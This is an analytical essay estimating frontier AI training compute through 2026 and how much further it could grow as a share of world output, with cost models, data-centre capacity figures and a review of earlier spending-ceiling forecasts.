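OpenAI's first two large reasoning models, o1 and o3, predicted text about as well as GPT-4o. But reinforcement learning raised OpenAI's score from 127 to 149, while the larger pretraining run for GPT-4.5 raised it only to 137.

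Epoch AI did not expect the reversal to last. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. From 1% of the pretraining budget, that rate makes the two stages equal after eight months, and from then on more reinforcement learning costs as much as more pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss data are consistent with a return to pretraining. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Larger runs would produce that pattern, but so would better algorithms. (The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it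 tests on a small amount of text.)

### What training compute still measures

When pretraining used most of the compute, total training compute described a run fairly well and predicted which model would be better. It no longer does either reliably. In 2025, a FLOP of reinforcement learning improved capability far more than a FLOP of pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ greatly. Epoch AI found that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times its compute. The trend of fivefold growth per year describes the most compute-intensive models, which were often not the best-performing ones.

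It is also harder to say where one training run ends. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger, and there is no agreed answer. The same problem arises when a company trains an existing model further for a new release. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

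These problems matter less for comparing training compute with world output than for predicting capability. The comparison depends on how large a run developers have paid for, regardless of how well the model turned out, so it should start from the largest run rather than the run behind the most capable model.

### The closed models of 2026

No research institute appears to have published a training-compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra or its successor GPT-6.2, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable, for Google's Gemini 4, or for any Grok model after Grok 4. Developers keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. In such cases Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, but its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested the method on models with known compute. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which now include all the leading models, because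 reinforcement learning changes the relation between compute and scores.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his view that outsiders had widely overestimated the figure and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the bound includes reinforcement learning. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the bound. If it is right, most of the company's 2026 models took less than five times GPT-4's compute, which is under four-tenths of a step.

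That makes some earlier estimates look high. Epoch AI had speculatively put Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Anthropic says it used to train most of its later models. Epoch AI had also extrapolated that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. That number will be harder to reach because most Claude models are below that threshold.

McCandlish said "most", so the statement may not cover Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. The best-known guess at their training compute comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong. He earlier inferred about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the Mythos class. That would be 62 times GPT-4's compute, almost exactly the ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-3. He based this on the computing power he thought a leading company had at the end of 2025, not on information about the run itself. He assumed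 that the company could devote the equivalent of 200,000 H100s to one run for three months, at 40% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would have delivered half as much, about 31 times GPT-4's compute.

After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov commented on backslashN's post with a lower estimate for the first version of Fable 5: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, only 14 times GPT-4's compute. He now applies the larger figure, about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, to a bigger model whose pretraining Anthropic has voluntarily delayed to January 2027. If he is right, Anthropic has not yet repeated the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but might do so in 2027. This is still one commentator's guess, and his revision by a factor of four, before adjusting for precision, suggests that anyone's guesses about these models are unreliable.

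There is more to go on for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that Astra was its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That confirms Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4.5. The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports, and each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without naming a source. With these numbers and 40% utilisation, the formula for training compute gives:

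100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 40% × 90 to 120 days ≈ 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Allowing for utilisation between 30% and 50% widens the range to between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 28 to 62 times GPT-4's compute. The total could be higher if pretraining took longer. *GPT 6*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, dates pretraining to about January to July 2026, and six months on all the chips at 40% utilisation would make about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's Aidan Clark, quoted by Siegler, used the figure of 100,000 GPUs for pretraining, so reinforcement learning may add to the total. Any training in 8-bit arithmetic would also raise it. A reasonable central guess is about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be slightly ahead of You's expectation that nobody would complete a pretraining run of that size before 2027.

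| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Times GPT-4 | Steps since GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | 0.7 | Institute's estimate |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 0.75 | Institute's estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 5 | under 0.4 | Developer's statement |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 0.6 | One commentator's guess |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 28 to 62 | 0.8 to 1.0 | Calculated from reported hardware |

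If training Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about threefold per year since GPT-4. That is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval for growth since 2020, though an undisclosed larger run would make the rate higher.

### What the largest data centres could do

Data centres offer a check on these guesses because they are harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI tracks large sites and expresses their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 250,000 H100-equivalents from December 2025 until late May 2026. This is equivalent to 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, so the hardware reported for Astra matches the site's capacity at the time.

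Abilene was much smaller than the largest site. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has since passed Prometheus. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists 550,000 Blackwell chips there, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s were equivalent to fewer than 8,000 H100s. A single run using all of Colossus 2, with GPT-4's length and utilisation, could therefore reach about 175 times GPT-4's compute, or 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be 1.2 steps.

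The number of GPT-4-sized runs a site could complete depends on the assumed utilisation, the share of peak speed its chips achieve. Lee's figure of about 70 for Microsoft's Atlanta site, which then had 370,000 H100-equivalents, implies utilisation of about half. At GPT-4's 34%, the figure would be 47. Plans for future sites deserve more caution. In December 2025 Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs per month by the end of 2027, which would take several million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later timetable puts the site at 890,000 in February 2027 and lists no expansion after that.

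Even a training run on Colossus 2 would fall short of the 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP that fivefold annual growth since GPT-4 would require by now, unless the run lasted twice as long or used 8-bit arithmetic. Doubling every seven months means growing only 3.3-fold a year. If developers keep training at one site at a time, for about three months and at the same precision, their largest runs can't grow much faster than that for long. They can connect several sites for a single run, but this is less efficient.

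These figures describe what is possible, and no one has reported a training run that used the whole of the largest site. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic), so no single developer has all of its chips. Owners also need chips to serve customers and test ideas. Safety concerns can limit training too, and in August 2026 they led OpenAI to hold back its largest planned run. The next increase may still be close. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that 400,000 GPUs are coming online for OpenAI's next round of training. If OpenAI used them all for as long as it trained Astra, the run would use four times Astra's compute, another third of a step.

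For calculating how much further training compute could grow from late 2026, the documented starting point is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but 10²⁷ is more likely. The choice matters little, because a factor of two is only a sixth of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a log scale. Starting from the capacity of the largest site, as if someone had already done a training run that large, would reduce the remaining growth by almost another third of a step.

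## How much more compute a given share of world output would buy

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion, or less than 0.03% of world output. A training run of about three months on all its chips would use roughly 100 times GPT-4's compute. At the same price per unit of compute, 1% of world output would pay for a run 3,700 times the size of GPT-4's, an increase equal to nearly two steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Developers have already taken about one of those steps, since GPT-6 Astra probably used close to 50 times GPT-4's compute. These results depend on which costs one counts and how quickly compute gets cheaper.

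### What GPT-3 and GPT-4 cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the final training run for GPT-4 had an amortised cost of $40 million. It also estimated that the hardware for the run cost $800 million to buy, which is most of the capital cost of the cluster.

Both figures can be retraced from the listed prices. Nvidia's A100 chip sold for about $15,000 in 2020. A complete server cost 1.66 times as much as the A100s inside it, because its price also covered ordinary processors, memory and a markup. The switches and cables that join servers into a cluster added about 23% to the cost of the servers. Each A100 in a working cluster therefore cost about $31,000, and 25,000 of them cost about $770 million, close to the published figure.

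To get from there to $40 million, Cottier and colleagues charge the training run only for the value that the hardware lost while the run was going on. They assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve, so that after one year it is worth 72% of its price. OpenAI started training GPT-4 about 21 months after A100s became available, when the cluster was worth some 57% of what it had cost. Over the 95 days of the run it lost about 8.4% of that:

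$770 million × 57% × 8.4% ≈ $37 million

Electricity brings the total to about $40 million.

The same procedure gives about $1.8 million for GPT-3's final run, on V100 chips that cost about $11,500 each. Cottier and colleagues published figures of $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4, which cover the hardware used over the whole development, including experiments and failed attempts. They assume that developing a model takes about 2.2 times the compute of the final run, so the two sets of figures agree.

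| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | $1.8 million | $40 million | 22 |
| Amortised hardware cost of the whole development | $4 million | $90 million | 22 |
| Purchase price of chips, servers and network, if GPT-3 ran on 10,000 chips | $240 million | $800 million | 3 |
| The same, if GPT-3 ran on 1,640 chips | $39 million | $800 million | 20 |

OpenAI used 67 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, at about 22 times the amortised cost, so each dollar bought three times as much compute. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, and cheaper compute, including better utilisation, accounts for the rest. The ratio of purchase prices is much less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chips it used for GPT-3.

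Cottier and colleagues expect their estimates of a model's purchase price to be right within a factor of two for models trained on GPUs, and their estimates of its amortised cost only within a factor of three or four, because amortised cost also depends on how long the chips ran. They checked the amortised method against two models whose developers had disclosed costs. Meta's log for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, implies that the run cost nearly $2 million, while the method gives $0.7 million. For the open model BLOOM, the final run's share of the project's budget was about $1.2 million, and the method gives $0.8 million. Both estimates were low, but two cases can't show whether the method is biased.

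The $800 million leaves out the building and its power equipment. These make up about a third of the cost of a modern AI data centre, so including them would bring the capital cost of GPT-4's cluster to about $1.2 billion. The $800 million also leaves out staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of total development costs in the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail. Salaries don't buy compute, so what follows excludes them.

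### How fast spending has grown

Cottier and colleagues collected 41 models, released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, that were among the ten most compute-intensive of their time. The amortised cost of such models rose by a factor of 2.4 per year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and the purchase price of the hardware rose by a factor of 2.5 per year. Without the models Google trained on its own chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess, the amortised cost rose about threefold per year.

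Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth by a factor of 2.4 per year leads to a run of about $1 billion at the beginning of 2027. That forecast has held up fairly well. At $25,000 to $50,000 per H100-equivalent, a range derived below, Astra's cluster of 250,000 H100-equivalents cost $6 billion to $12.5 billion. A run of 105 days uses up about 7% of a four-year life, so its amortised cost was some $450 million to $900 million. (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2024 that somebody would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. On this accounting he was about two years early.)

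Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs higher, at 3.5-fold per year. That rate fits the years up to early 2025 better than the period since. If Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute used in the largest runs has grown about threefold per year since GPT-4, and their cost has only about doubled each year because chips have improved. Annual cost growth of 2.4- to 3-fold therefore seems reasonable for projections, and perhaps a little high.

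### How fast compute gets cheaper

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. To measure it, Epoch AI divided the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, speed per dollar rose about 49% per year after adjusting for inflation, or 45% without the adjustment. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. Epoch AI weights each operation by the number of bits in the numbers involved, so a developer's switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't count as an improvement.

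The trend rests on only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% per year. But a longer comparison supports the 49% figure. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much computing speed per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Over nine years, that is also growth of 49% per year.

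Whole clusters seem to have improved more slowly than chips. Epoch AI found, in a study quoted by the website Human Progress, that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold per year while their hardware cost doubled, so performance per dollar rose by only 25% per year. The two clusters already described suggest a rate between that and the rate for chips. New Carlisle could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, and it cost about 29 times as much as GPT-4's cluster, including its building. Over nearly four years, that is an improvement of about 40% per year.

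The gap exists partly because chips are only part of the cost. In its cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI assumes a yearly cost of 24% of the price for servers and networking and 13% for the building. These rates and the model's totals imply that about $24 billion of the $38 billion in capital goes on servers and networking, and $14 billion on the building and power equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, on Investing.com, reports that the research firm Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total, with generators and turbines (6%) and transformers (5%) as the largest items.

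Chips that do more operations per watt can reduce the number of electrical transformers needed for a given amount of compute, even though they don't make each transformer cheaper. Suppose compute per dollar spent on servers and networking grows by 49% per year for four years, a 4.9-fold increase. If the building's cost per unit of compute stayed the same, compute per dollar for the whole cluster would grow only 2.0-fold. In the supercomputer study, power use doubled yearly while performance grew 2.5-fold, so operations per watt rose by 25% per year. If that continues and building costs scale with power, compute per dollar for the whole cluster would grow 3.6-fold.

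### The formula

Headroom is the factor by which training compute can still grow before it reaches a stated limit. When the limit is a share of world output, the formula is:

headroom = (s × Y ÷ K) × p × t

- *s* is the ceiling share, the largest fraction of one year's world output that anybody would spend on the cluster for a single training run.
- *Y* is world output in that year, in dollars at market exchange rates.
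- *K* is the capital cost of a large present-day cluster, including the building and power equipment.
- *p* is the price-performance gain: how many times more computing speed a dollar buys at the later date than it did when the present cluster's owner paid *K*.
- *t* is the change in run length, the length of the future run divided by the length of a run today.

The part in brackets is the number of present-day clusters the money would buy at today's price. The formula omits utilisation and numerical precision because it holds them constant. A change in either would multiply the result by another factor. The result is a multiple of the run that the whole present cluster could complete, whether or not anyone has done such a run.

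The formula compares a share of one year's output with the full price of a cluster, but large sites take longer than a year to build. Epoch AI gives a build time of about two years for gigawatt-scale data centres. Investors willing to pay 1% of output in each of two years could therefore afford a cluster twice as large as the formula suggests.

### A worked example

New Carlisle had about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026. A run of 100 days at 35% utilisation would come to:

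700,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 35% × 100 days ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is 100 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One per cent of world output is $1.28 trillion, which would buy 37 clusters at $35 billion each. With *p* and *t* both equal to 1, headroom is therefore 37, and the run would use 3,700 times GPT-4's compute, or about 7.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 1.9 steps from GPT-4 and 1.0 step, or a factor of 77, from Astra. The cluster would have 26 million H100-equivalents, about 17 times as many as Colossus 2, the largest existing site.

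Some of the inputs are more reliable than others. The assumed utilisation and run length are reasonable because they are close to the 34% utilisation and run of 90 to 100 days reported for GPT-4. Epoch AI's separate timeline also supports the capacity figure, giving 690,000 H100-equivalents for March 2026.

The $35 billion is a plausible price for the New Carlisle site but may not predict the cost of the next one well. The site has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, so it cost $32 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein's figures imply $30 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion for a typical site. These prices are similar, but they are for power capacity, and the amount of compute in a gigawatt depends on the chips.

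New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, or about $52,000 with its share of the server and network, using Cottier and colleagues' ratios and excluding the building. Blackwell chips provide the same compute for less money. Epoch AI's $38 billion figure is based on a gigawatt of Blackwell servers, and Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI has installed mostly Blackwell chips, holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 needs about a gigawatt and cost about $38 billion, it cost $25,000 per H100-equivalent, half as much as New Carlisle. At that price, 1% of world output would buy about 7,200 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1 steps instead of 1.9.

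A developer that designs its own chips can also buy more compute with the same share of output. Epoch AI finds that Google's own TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times as much speed per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Part of that advantage comes from accounting, because Google pays production cost plus a manufacturing partner's margin, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's much larger margin.

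### Results for different shares

The table assumes New Carlisle's price and 100-day training runs. The last two columns add four years of chip improvement at 49% per year, a factor of 4.9, and keep world output at its 2026 level. The 49% is net of inflation, so output should be measured net of inflation too.

| Share of world output | Dollars | Times GPT-4, 2026 prices | Steps from GPT-4 | Times GPT-4, after four years | Steps from GPT-4 |
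|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $128 billion | 370 | 1.4 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| 1% | $1.28 trillion | 3,700 | 1.9 | 18,000 | 2.3 |
| 3% | $3.84 trillion | 11,000 | 2.2 | 54,000 | 2.6 |

Astra is at about 0.9 steps, so subtracting 0.9 from any entry gives the number of steps beyond Astra. At 2026 prices, 0.1% of world output would pay for another half a step, and 3% would pay for another 1.3 steps. After four years of cheaper chips, 0.1% would pay for another 0.9 steps and 3% for another 1.7.

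Raising spending thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3% of world output, adds only 0.8 steps, because each step multiplies compute by about 67. The entries in the last two columns are somewhat high because they are based on the whole cluster improving as fast as its chips. Using the factor of 3.6 for a cluster including its building lowers each of them by less than a tenth of a step.

The formula can also give the share of world output needed for a training run of a given size. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. At New Carlisle's price, the cluster for a 100-day run of that size would cost $3.3 trillion, or 2.6% of world output. If compute per dollar improved by 49% a year for four years, the cost would fall to about $670 billion, or 0.5%.

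### Why the amortised cost gives too high an answer

Suppose the 1% covers the amortised cost of the run instead. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre costs its owner $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including capital and operating costs. A 100-day run using New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts would therefore cost $2.6 billion. One per cent of world output would pay for 500 such runs, so it seems to allow a single run 500 times as large, or 50,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

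That run would need 500 clusters the size of New Carlisle at once. They would cost $17.5 trillion, nearly 14% of world output and more than half of US GDP, and someone would have to raise that money before the run began. The developer's amortised cost covers only 100 days of the cluster's use, on the assumption that others will pay for the remaining years. That is reasonable for one run on an existing cluster, but no $17.5 trillion cluster exists for a developer to rent.

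The industry also could not accumulate such a cluster by spending 1% of world output every year. If the hardware lasts four years, the total cost of the hardware in use would level off at about 4% of a year's output, enough to buy 146 New Carlisles. A developer that used all of those chips for a single run would still have less than a third of the compute implied by the amortised calculation.

The amortised figure also depends on a guess about how long chips stay useful. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The apparent headroom would then range from 330 to 610. The capital cost doesn't depend on this assumption, since the owner must pay it in full either way.

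### When spending would reach 1%

If the cost of the largest cluster keeps growing faster than world output, the number of years until it reaches a ceiling is:

years = ln(s × Y ÷ K) ÷ ln(g ÷ y)

Here *g* is the yearly growth factor of the cluster's cost, *y* is the yearly growth factor of world output in dollars, and ln is the natural logarithm. The IMF's April projections imply that *y* is about 1.046 from 2026 to 2031. The table starts at the beginning of 2027 with a cluster costing $35 billion.

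| Yearly growth in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years to 1% | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Study of AI supercomputers | 5.6 | 2032 |
| 2.4 | Cottier and colleagues, all models | 4.3 | 2031 |
| 3.0 | The same, without Google's chips | 3.4 | 2030 |
| 3.5 | Epoch AI, since 2020 | 3.0 | End of 2029 |

If costs grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3 each year, a single cluster would cost 1% of world output in 2030 or 2031. With that spending and cheaper chips, a training run would use 15,000 to 22,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, or about 2.3 to 2.4 steps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

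Some evidence points to a later date. Astra's cluster cost between a sixth and a third of the $35 billion, and starting from that cost adds one to two years. Record capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold per year, and dividing by the improvement in chips gives cost growth of only about 2.2-fold per year. Epoch AI's supercomputer study projected that the leading system of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and ITPro reported the projection under the headline *$200 billion to build a data center?* A $200 billion system would take only 0.13% of world output in 2030. If costs then doubled each year, they would reach 1% about three years later.

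At least one company's spending is growing faster than any of these rates. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and if its spending kept quadrupling each year, it would pass 1% of world output in 2029. But this spending includes experiments and serving customers, and a company's total can grow faster than the cost of any one cluster. Total purchases of AI chips are growing more slowly. In Epoch AI's data, they rose 56%, from $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60 billion a year later. A cluster whose cost more than doubles each year would take a growing share of that market, which can't continue forever.

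Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as world output. Training compute then grows about 1.5-fold per year, the product of a 1.45-fold gain in chip price-performance and 4.6% growth in world output, both before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, another increase as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes ten years, compared with 2.8 years for the original. If whole clusters improve by only 25% per year, as the supercomputer study suggests, it takes about 17 years.

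Growth in world output adds very little. The IMF expects about 2.5% a year after inflation at market exchange rates, which over ten years would add less than a fifteenth of a step. According to The Korea Times, the IMF's latest forecasts also assume that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, which is hard to reconcile with one cluster costing more than a trillion dollars.

### Which inputs matter most

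The next table varies one input at a time and shows how much the answer changes. The ceiling stays fixed in every row except the first, where it is the input that varies.

| Input | Range | Change in compute | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling share | 0.1% to 3% | 30 times | 0.8 |
| Kind of cost | Capital or amortised | 14 times | 0.6 |
| Time for chips to improve, at 49% per year | None or four years | 4.9 times | 0.4 |
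| Price-performance gain over four years | 25% or 49% per year | 2 times | 0.2 |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $50,000 or $25,000 | 2 times | 0.2 |
| Run length | 100 or 200 days | 2 times | 0.2 |
| Utilisation | 30% or 50% | 1.7 times | 0.1 |
| World output in dollars | 2026 or 2031 | 1.25 times | 0.05 |

The engineering inputs matter surprisingly little. A developer that paid the lower price, trained for 200 days and reached 50% utilisation would get nearly six times as much compute as in the worked example, but that adds only 0.4 steps. A 200-day run is plausible. Cottier and colleagues cite a trend of training runs lengthening by a factor of 1.2 per year, which would double their length in four years.

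The table leaves out GPT-4's own training compute because it changes both the size of a step and the starting point. If OpenAI used half as much compute as the leak suggests, GPT-4 was closer to GPT-3, so each step is smaller and 1% of world output at 2026 prices is 2.5 steps from GPT-4. If OpenAI used twice as much, the distance is 1.5 steps. This uncertainty affects the answer more than any input in the table. Counting from Astra instead narrows the range to between 0.9 and 1.2 steps, though Astra's own compute is uncertain by about a factor of two.

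When the cluster doesn't yet exist, there is a right choice between capital and amortised cost, so that choice needn't add uncertainty. The maximum share of world output that would be spent is harder to settle, because no measurement of chips or data centres can show whether investors or governments would stop at 0.1% or at 3%. Going from the lower share to the higher would increase compute about as much as eight years of improvement in chips.

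## Spending ceilings that forecasters have proposed since 2018

Most forecasters who have proposed a numerical ceiling have chosen 1% of US GDP, or about 0.25% of world output. The earliest calculated that training costs would reach that level by 2024 if the trend at the time continued. Costs are still far below it. OpenAI's training run for GPT-6 Astra had an amortised cost of roughly $450 million to $900 million, less than 0.003% of US GDP, and the entire New Carlisle data centre cost $35 billion, or 0.11%.

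### Carey and the trend of 2018

The first of these forecasts responded to OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. It thought the absolute limits to this growth were far away, because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

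Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, asked how long anyone could afford the growth in compute used for the largest AI experiments. That compute was growing tenfold in just under a year, while hardware took between 4 and 12 years to become ten times cheaper, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go, and estimated that it had cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs.

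Carey based his ceiling on the US government, which he took to be the richest possible buyer. He assumed that it would spend at most 1% of GDP on one experiment, then about $200 billion, because it had once spent that share on the Manhattan Project. Going from $10 million to $200 billion takes 4.3 tenfold increases, so the trend would reach the ceiling in five or six years, in 2023 or 2024. For private companies he set a limit of $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year, which they would reach by early 2023 at the latest. Even a new kind of chip that made compute a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years.

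Carey called these dates upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner. It had already almost stopped. According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3 used only about twice as much.

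Carey's ceiling did not cause this slowdown. GPT-3's final run cost about $1.8 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of his limit for private companies, so developers could have spent far more but chose not to. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a Congressional committee that the trend would last another five years, which would have meant runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2023, a thousand times GPT-4's compute. Carey was right to doubt this, but he expected companies to run out of money, and they never came close to doing so.

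### Cotra's 1% of the largest economy

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential of these forecasts, a report estimating when somebody could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. It's known as the "biological anchors" report because she based the compute requirement on biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's spending assumptions with the results of a forecasting tournament.

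Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years to reach $100 billion in 2040. She based the 2040 figure on the finances of large technology companies. They held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, their market value was about ten times that, and she thought they could borrow up to half of their market value. That would support a project costing several hundred billion dollars, and the final training run might account for between a tenth and a half of the total.

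Cotra set a long-run limit on spending of 1% of the largest country's GDP, citing the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme. She assumed the limit would grow with the economy at 3% a year and projected that spending would reach it in the early or mid-2040s.

She considered using a share of world output but decided against it. Companies were becoming more global, but she expected coordination across the world to be weaker than within something the size of a nation, so she would have wanted a smaller percentage of world output anyway. National GDP also offered more precedents for comparison. She was quite unsure about this choice and thought a better method would start from the profit a company could expect from such a model.

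The coordination argument is strongest if a government pays. Private investors abroad need little coordination to fund an American data centre, since they can just buy shares or bonds. But a ceiling set as a share of world output assumes that they would all back the same project, so her preference for a lower number still seems reasonable for a single run.

Cotra priced compute at rental rates, so her cap applies to the amortised cost. If it applied to the cluster's capital cost, which is about fifteen times higher, spending would reach the cap in about 2034 or 2035.

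Her forecast for 2025 was too high by about a factor of two. At New Carlisle's price per chip, the run for Grok 4, the largest known in 2025, had an amortised cost of about half a billion dollars. (In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, Cotra had said that a billion-dollar run by 2025 now looked a little less likely.)

The tournament forecasts were much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, and asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost. Their median answer was $35 million by the end of 2024. Their answers for later years implied that spending would then double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050, a figure Astra passed in 2026.

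The forecasters' starting figure, for 2024, was below the $40 million that OpenAI had already spent in secret on GPT-4's training run, which finished while the tournament was still going on. Cotra had assumed that the most expensive run at any time would probably be unpublished, but Hadshar found no sign in the forecasters' reasoning that they had considered this. Many of them had simply estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier.

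### Lohn and Musser's trend line

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew nearly twelvefold a year. At Google's rental rates, a training run that kept to the trend would have cost about $450 million by the end of 2021.

They didn't choose a ceiling share. They worked out when one run would cost as much as various famous projects:

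| Cost of one run on the trend line | Date |
|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory, $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo, at today's scale, $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP, if compute prices stay constant | June 2026 |
| US GDP, if compute per dollar doubles every two years | May 2027 |

Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend even as much on a single model as the search for the Higgs boson cost. They concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years and perhaps already had, since GPT-3 was below the trend line when it came out.

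That conclusion was right, as US GDP in 2026 was tens of thousands of times the cost of the largest run. However, the forecasters also expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and less on raw compute. Growth can still be very fast after a trend of nearly twelvefold a year breaks. Astra took about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, which over six years is growth of between three- and fourfold a year.

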